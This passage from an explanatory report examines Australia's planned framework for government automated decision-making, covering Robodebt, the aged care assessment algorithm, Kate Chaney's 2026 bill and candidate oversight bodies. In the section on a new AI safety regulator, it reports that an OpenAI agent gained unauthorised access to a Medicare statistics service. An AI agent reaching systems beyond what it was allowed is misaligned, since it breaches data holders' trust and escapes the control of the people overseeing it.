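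Submitters wanted consistency, but not necessarily identical rules. The Law Council argued in February 2025 that the framework must be flexible enough to keep pace with technology. In the survey, 11 of the 20 respondents thought agencies should be able to change their rules to suit their own needs or those of the public, while seven wanted every agency to have the same rules. Asked whether the same rules should apply to all types of decision, 25 per cent said yes, 35 per cent wanted them to vary and 10 per cent did not answer, and the department did not account for the rest. Flexibility makes sense for backdating or the timing of notices, but much less for the duty to make lawful decisions.

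### Would the safeguards have stopped Robodebt?

The table compares how each safeguard might have dealt with Robodebt's averaging of income.

| Safeguard | Who must act first | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The agency | Little, unless someone could block the launch, because officials already had figures and legal advice against averaging |
| Reasonable-steps duty | The responsible official | Could have stopped the scheme before launch, since an officer could not lawfully raise a debt on an average alone |
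| Audit | The auditor | Could have stopped it early if the auditor had tested the rule against the Act |
| Updates when the law changes | The agency | None, because the rule was wrong from the start |
| Human referral of adverse decisions | The agency | Would have put an officer between the average and the debt |
| Substitution | An official who notices an error | Would probably have corrected individual debts only |
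| Reasons on request | The recipient | Could have revealed the averaging to people who asked |
| Merits review | The recipient | Already available, but it did not stop the scheme |

If cases had been referred to humans, DHS would soon have run short of staff, because it was sending as many notices in a week as compliance officers had once reviewed files in a year. It would have had to slow down, hire far more people or let officers approve debts without checking them. The Ombudsman warned that a "human in the loop" can be deceptive for this reason.

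Merits review depended on people challenging their debts, which they often lacked the knowledge or means to do. According to HTI, the tribunal reviewed only five of every 10,000 Robodebts. None of the department's three models would by itself have changed this, since recipients already had a right to review. To expose systemic faults, HTI suggested requiring the tribunal's registry to report data on ADM cases to the Administrative Review Council, which Parliament re-established in 2024.

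### The aged care algorithm

A newer program, Support at Home, tests whether the proposals would work when the law itself prescribes the formula. Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has assigned older Australians in the program to one of eight levels of government-funded home support, using information about their needs that an assessor enters into the Integrated Assessment Tool. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question* reports that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing describes it as a classification algorithm that follows the Aged Care Rules 2025, not as AI.

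Assessors could previously override the tool, and HelloCare (2025) reports that official guidance from May 2025 still allowed them to accept or adjust its results. A Senate inquiry later heard that the decision to remove the override was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support at Home decisions?*. According to internal emails from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026), officials known as assessment delegates formally decide the level, but must use the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules.

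The aged care assessment tool rated some people as needing less support than they already had. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that requests for review rose nearly sixfold. The health department attributed wrong results to what assessors had entered, and independent MP Monique Ryan replied that the department had "missed the point", according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*.

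The health department then let assessors reopen and amend an assessment, but not overrule the result. Critics called this a workaround in The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Editing can correct a mistaken entry, but if accurate entries produce too low a level, an assessor could change the result only by making the record less accurate. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm* reports that the Government also committed A$18.1 million to reviewing and refining the algorithm.

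In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman found that the health department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports his concern that assessors could not change results they judged clinically inappropriate. The Government expected to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. Kate Chaney, an independent MP who has introduced a private member's bill on automated decision-making, had already criticised a late fix that covered only "clearly incorrect" cases, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. That threshold could exclude someone whose rating is one level too low if the error is open to argument.

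Several of the proposed safeguards might not address this problem. A ban on automating discretion may not apply, because the rules replaced the assessor's judgement with a formula. A program limited to favourable decisions could still approve too little funding. Even the substitution power might not help, because a delegate formally makes the decision and because a result that follows the prescribed method is legally correct even if it is clinically wrong. A merits reviewer bound by the same rules would face the same obstacle.

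The framework would therefore need to prevail over conflicting rules, or Parliament would need to change the aged care law directly. In an interim report, a Senate committee called for immediate changes to that law to let assessors override the algorithm. It found that flawed automated scoring was causing severe delays in care, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026).

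## How far has the reform got, and who would enforce it?

Nearly two years after the public consultation closed, the Government appears not to have published a draft bill, a timetable or a second consultation paper for the framework. Ministers and officials have described the work several times since August 2025, and their wording has changed. The wording matters because an agency can be taken to court for breaching an Act, but usually not for departing from a code of practice or written guidance.

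### What the Government has said since August 2025

In its August 2025 summary of responses, the Attorney-General's Department wrote that it "is considering the development of a consistent framework". On its consultation web page, the department said it would use the feedback to help implement recommendation 17.1. The page did not mention recommendation 17.2 and, at the end of July 2026, still showed no later step.

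The Government was more specific on 1 April 2026, when it tabled its reply to a Senate committee on artificial intelligence that had finished in November 2024. In that reply, the Australian Government (2026) wrote that the department "is developing a consistent legislative framework" in response to both recommendations. The framework would be technology-neutral, so the same rules could apply to an AI system and to a simple formula. It would also make key legislative provisions more consistent, including those on safeguards and transparency. The Government did not name a body to monitor or audit agencies in that passage.

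On 20 July 2026, six ministers announced five priorities for AI safety. *AI Consumer safety priorities*, by Rowland, Wells and colleagues, sets out a promise to develop "a framework to better regulate" federal agencies' use of automated decision-making (ADM), with Attorney-General Michelle Rowland leading the work. *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules*, by Ikonomou, reports that the industry minister, Tim Ayres, said on radio the same day that Rowland would work towards transparency and a clear code of practice for the whole public service. Ayres also said a person should always be responsible in the chain of decision-making.

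Between August and April the department went from "considering" a framework to "developing" one, and described it as "legislative". The July promise does not use that word. The Government may still have intended to legislate, since an Act is one way to "better regulate" agencies and a code can operate under an Act. But a code without an Act behind it would leave people like the Robodebt recipients with little to enforce in court.

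In September a spokesperson for Rowland said the department was still consulting widely so that the framework would be "appropriate, effective, and durable". CathNews, which carried the statement, said the Government was working on its own bill, but the spokesperson's quoted words mention only a framework. Neither the April reply nor the July announcement gave a date. Kate Chaney MP's *Chaney dubious about 'devil in the AI detail'* (2026), a press summary from August, notes that ministers did not say when the new measures would be in place.

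### Who would check that agencies comply?

*Submission to the Attorney-General Department consultation paper on ADM reform* criticised the department for concentrating on legislation and regulation while neglecting enforcement and accountability. It called for controls before systems launch, active monitoring, and an independent body to enforce standards across government. It also recommended that agencies set transparency requirements when buying ADM systems. This would help with the trade-secrets objection, because suppliers would know before signing what the agency might have to disclose.

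The criticism is partly fair. The department had suggested external audits and a personal duty on whoever controls a system, so it did not ignore accountability. But an audit achieves little if the agency can disregard its findings, so somebody outside the agency would need the power to act on them.

Recommendation 17.2 allowed for either a new body or an expanded existing one, and the Government has not indicated which it prefers in its statements since August 2025. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who has already examined Robodebt and the aged care algorithm, is the obvious candidate for expansion. In a policy paper published in March, *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, Chaney (2026) proposed that a body such as the Ombudsman ensure compliance with the entire framework. Chaney argued that the Ombudsman's current oversight is a very limited safeguard because the office has few resources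 and no mandatory ADM rules to enforce.

Chaney also argued that Robodebt's unlawfulness went undetected for lack of proper independent oversight. But the Ombudsman investigated the scheme in 2017, so more money alone would not have been enough. The Ombudsman also needed a duty to test the rules against the Act, and early access to legal advice. Even with that duty and advice, the Ombudsman can recommend that an agency stop using a system but cannot order it to.

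A new body could have that power from the start and could recruit the software and statistics specialists needed to check systems for bias. But it would take longer to set up, and Parliament would have to separate its work from that of the Ombudsman and the OAIC. Complaints are a useful warning that a system is failing, and they would still go mainly to the Ombudsman, so the two bodies would have to share information.

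The OAIC is a third possibility, at least for disclosure. It will enforce the new privacy duty and has already checked 23 agencies' websites for its *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* adds that nine agencies mentioned ADM in their published information without confirming that they used it, and that none published guidelines or policies on how they used it. An auditor able to inspect agencies' systems could check for ADM directly instead of relying on their websites. However, the OAIC's expertise is in information rights, not in whether a formula correctly applies social security law.

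On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced another regulator, this one for AI safety. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), it would enforce new duties on frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models. They would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly, or face significant penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* explains that the Government was responding to an incident in June, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics service. The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the standards would apply to frontier companies that want to operate in Australia.

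As announced, the regulator would not fill the gap that recommendation 17.2 identified. Its duties would fall on AI companies, not on agencies that automate decisions, and most federal ADM uses no AI. Robodebt would have been outside its remit, and so would the aged care algorithm as the health department describes it. If an agency built a system on a frontier model, the regulator might learn whether the model was secure, but not whether the agency's decisions were lawful. The AI Safety Institute, which the Government set up to test models and advise ministers, cannot fill the gap either, because the Government has said the institute will not be a regulator.

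For now, new ADM laws get some outside scrutiny before they pass. OPC warns agencies that Senate committees reviewing legislation will ask whether a program may make discretionary decisions, whether it might apply preset criteria too rigidly, and whether the agency consulted the department. This scrutiny may improve the wording of an Act, but it can't reveal faults in a program that the agency writes later.

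### Kate Chaney's bill

Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026 in the House of Representatives on 7 September, seconded by fellow independent Monique Ryan. Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) presents the bill as Australia's first mandatory, legislated framework for automated decision-making in government. The bill would regulate automation that other Acts authorise, but would not give agencies new powers to automate.

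The table compares the bill with the options in the department's consultation paper. The bill's details come from OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a parliamentary tracking page whose machine-written summary carries a warning that it may contain errors.

| Subject | The department's options | Chaney's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Final decisions only, or all administrative action | Significant automated administrative action by Commonwealth bodies |
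| Discretion | Stricter safeguards, such as referral to a person | A general ban on automating discretionary judgements, with specified exceptions |
| Risk assessment | A possible duty before launch | A mandatory assessment before automation |
| Explanation | Mostly existing rights to reasons | Notice and a meaningful explanation for people affected |
| Correction | A power to replace a decision, on one of several grounds | Human override for high-risk automation |
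| Public record | Statistics, possibly in a central register | A public register of systems |
| Outside checks | Regular external audits | Review and audit by the Ombudsman |

The bill goes furthest beyond the department's options by banning the automation of discretion, which is close to what the Ombudsman had recommended, and by specifying who would audit agencies. It would also make compulsory several measures that the department had raised only as possibilities. Much would depend on two thresholds, "significant" and "high-risk", which an agency might read narrowly, and on whether the right to override prevailed over rules that prescribe a result, such as those in aged care.

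Chaney's March policy paper explains the thinking behind the bill and is in places more detailed than the bill. It proposed publishing how each system works, including the weights it gives to different factors and the results of pre-launch tests. The department had preferred to publish general principles or case studies. Chaney accepted exceptions for commercially confidential tools and for algorithms that people could game, but wanted these exceptions kept to a minimum.

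The paper also identified a weakness in the usual approach to merits review. Relying on media reports about the planned tool for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, it described an appeal in which the tribunal could only tell the agency to reassess the person and enter the new information into the same program. The department's three models of merits review would help little here, because they all concern who can ask for a review. Chaney proposed that an external reviewer should be able to remake high-risk decisions by hand. The paper also wanted a rapid internal review, since an NDIS review could take up to 90 days.

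Chaney surveyed constituents in Curtin, her Western Australian electorate, and received 761 responses. More than 80 per cent were uncomfortable with the Government using automated systems to help make decisions, and nearly 80 per cent wanted mandatory, legislated rules. Nearly 85 per cent wanted to be told when ADM affected them, but only about 65 per cent supported publishing the details of each system. The survey is far larger than the department's, but it covers one electorate and its respondents were also self-selected. The gap between support for notifying people and support for publishing system details is still informative, because the same people answered both questions.

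The Government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), another press summary. Labor has a majority in the House of Representatives, so the bill cannot pass there without Government votes. OPAX still listed the bill as before Parliament in late November, with no formal vote recorded. Chaney held up a copy and told reporters "This can be done", so she seems to have intended the bill partly as a demonstration.

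### The dispute over delay

Critics' main objection is that agencies are launching new systems while the department is still considering its options. Patricia Sparrow, chief executive of Council on the Ageing Australia, told The Medical Republic that government should not automate important decisions today while "promising to work out the rules tomorrow". The public sector union sought a halt to complex automated decision-making. In October, The Queenslander's *Burnout warning as AI rolled out for public servants* (2026) reported concerns about AI automating decisions within the public service, along with a warning that agencies must consult workers when they adopt it.

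The NDIS is one of the critics' main examples. A 2026 reform bill would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", which iTnews explains include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. Ed Santow, co-director of HTI and a former Human Rights Commissioner, said that an automated NDIS decision would be harder to review. In June, UTS (2026) also objected that the bill "winds back many of the usual protections" that apply when a person decides. The bill would therefore authorise the kind of automation that the Ombudsman wanted to prohibit, before the Government had settled its general rules. The framework would later have to exempt the NDIS or override a recently passed law.

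Another dispute concerns the targeted compliance framework, which penalises people on unemployment benefits who do not meet their obligations. In 2024, officials began suspending some of its most severe automated penalties because of an error-riddled computer system and failures to implement social security policy. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported on 20 October 2026 that the penalties would resume the following week. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations said it was putting in place "necessary IT changes" and "improved guidance and training". Advocates said the Government had not shown how it had fixed the unfair and unlawful decisions.

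Better software and training may have solved the problem, but outsiders cannot easily tell. Under a framework with compulsory audits, the employment department could have published an independent test of the corrected system before restoring the penalties. Without such a test, the public has to choose between the department's assurance and the advocates' doubts, in a program where a wrong decision can take away the income someone lives on.

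In its April reply, the Australian Government said it would build on existing protections, including the administrative and privacy law that already applies to agencies. It said the department was working across government to keep the new framework consistent with reforms on AI and privacy.

Without coordination, an agency might have to give one explanation under privacy law and a different one under the framework, which would waste effort and confuse the public. But the right to ask how a decision was made, which the August 2026 privacy draft omitted, now has to wait for the framework as well. Fraser (2026), in *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*, notes that the Government abandoned a plan for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI after two and a half years of consultation and expert advice. Fraser regards the July priorities as mostly old initiatives, including the regulation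 of ADM, that the Government had neglected for months or years.

The Policy for the Responsible Use of AI in Government, updated in December 2025, already requires agencies to assess the impact of AI tools, keep an internal register and name accountable officials. But as Chaney points out, the policy has no legislation behind it and does not apply to ADM that uses no AI. Under the policy, an agency must assess an AI tool that helps staff decide claims, but could introduce another income-averaging formula without any assessment.

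The critics overstate parts of their case. Chaney told Parliament that the Government had accepted recommendations to introduce a legal framework and establish a monitoring body, but the Commission had asked it only to consider both. The September press summary on Chaney's website says at least 23 agencies were using ADM, but the OAIC had counted agencies with authority to use it. These errors do not weaken the complaint about delay. The Government has been considering the recommendations for more than three years, and some basic duties, such as listing automated systems in a public register, do not depend on the outcome of AI or privacy reform.
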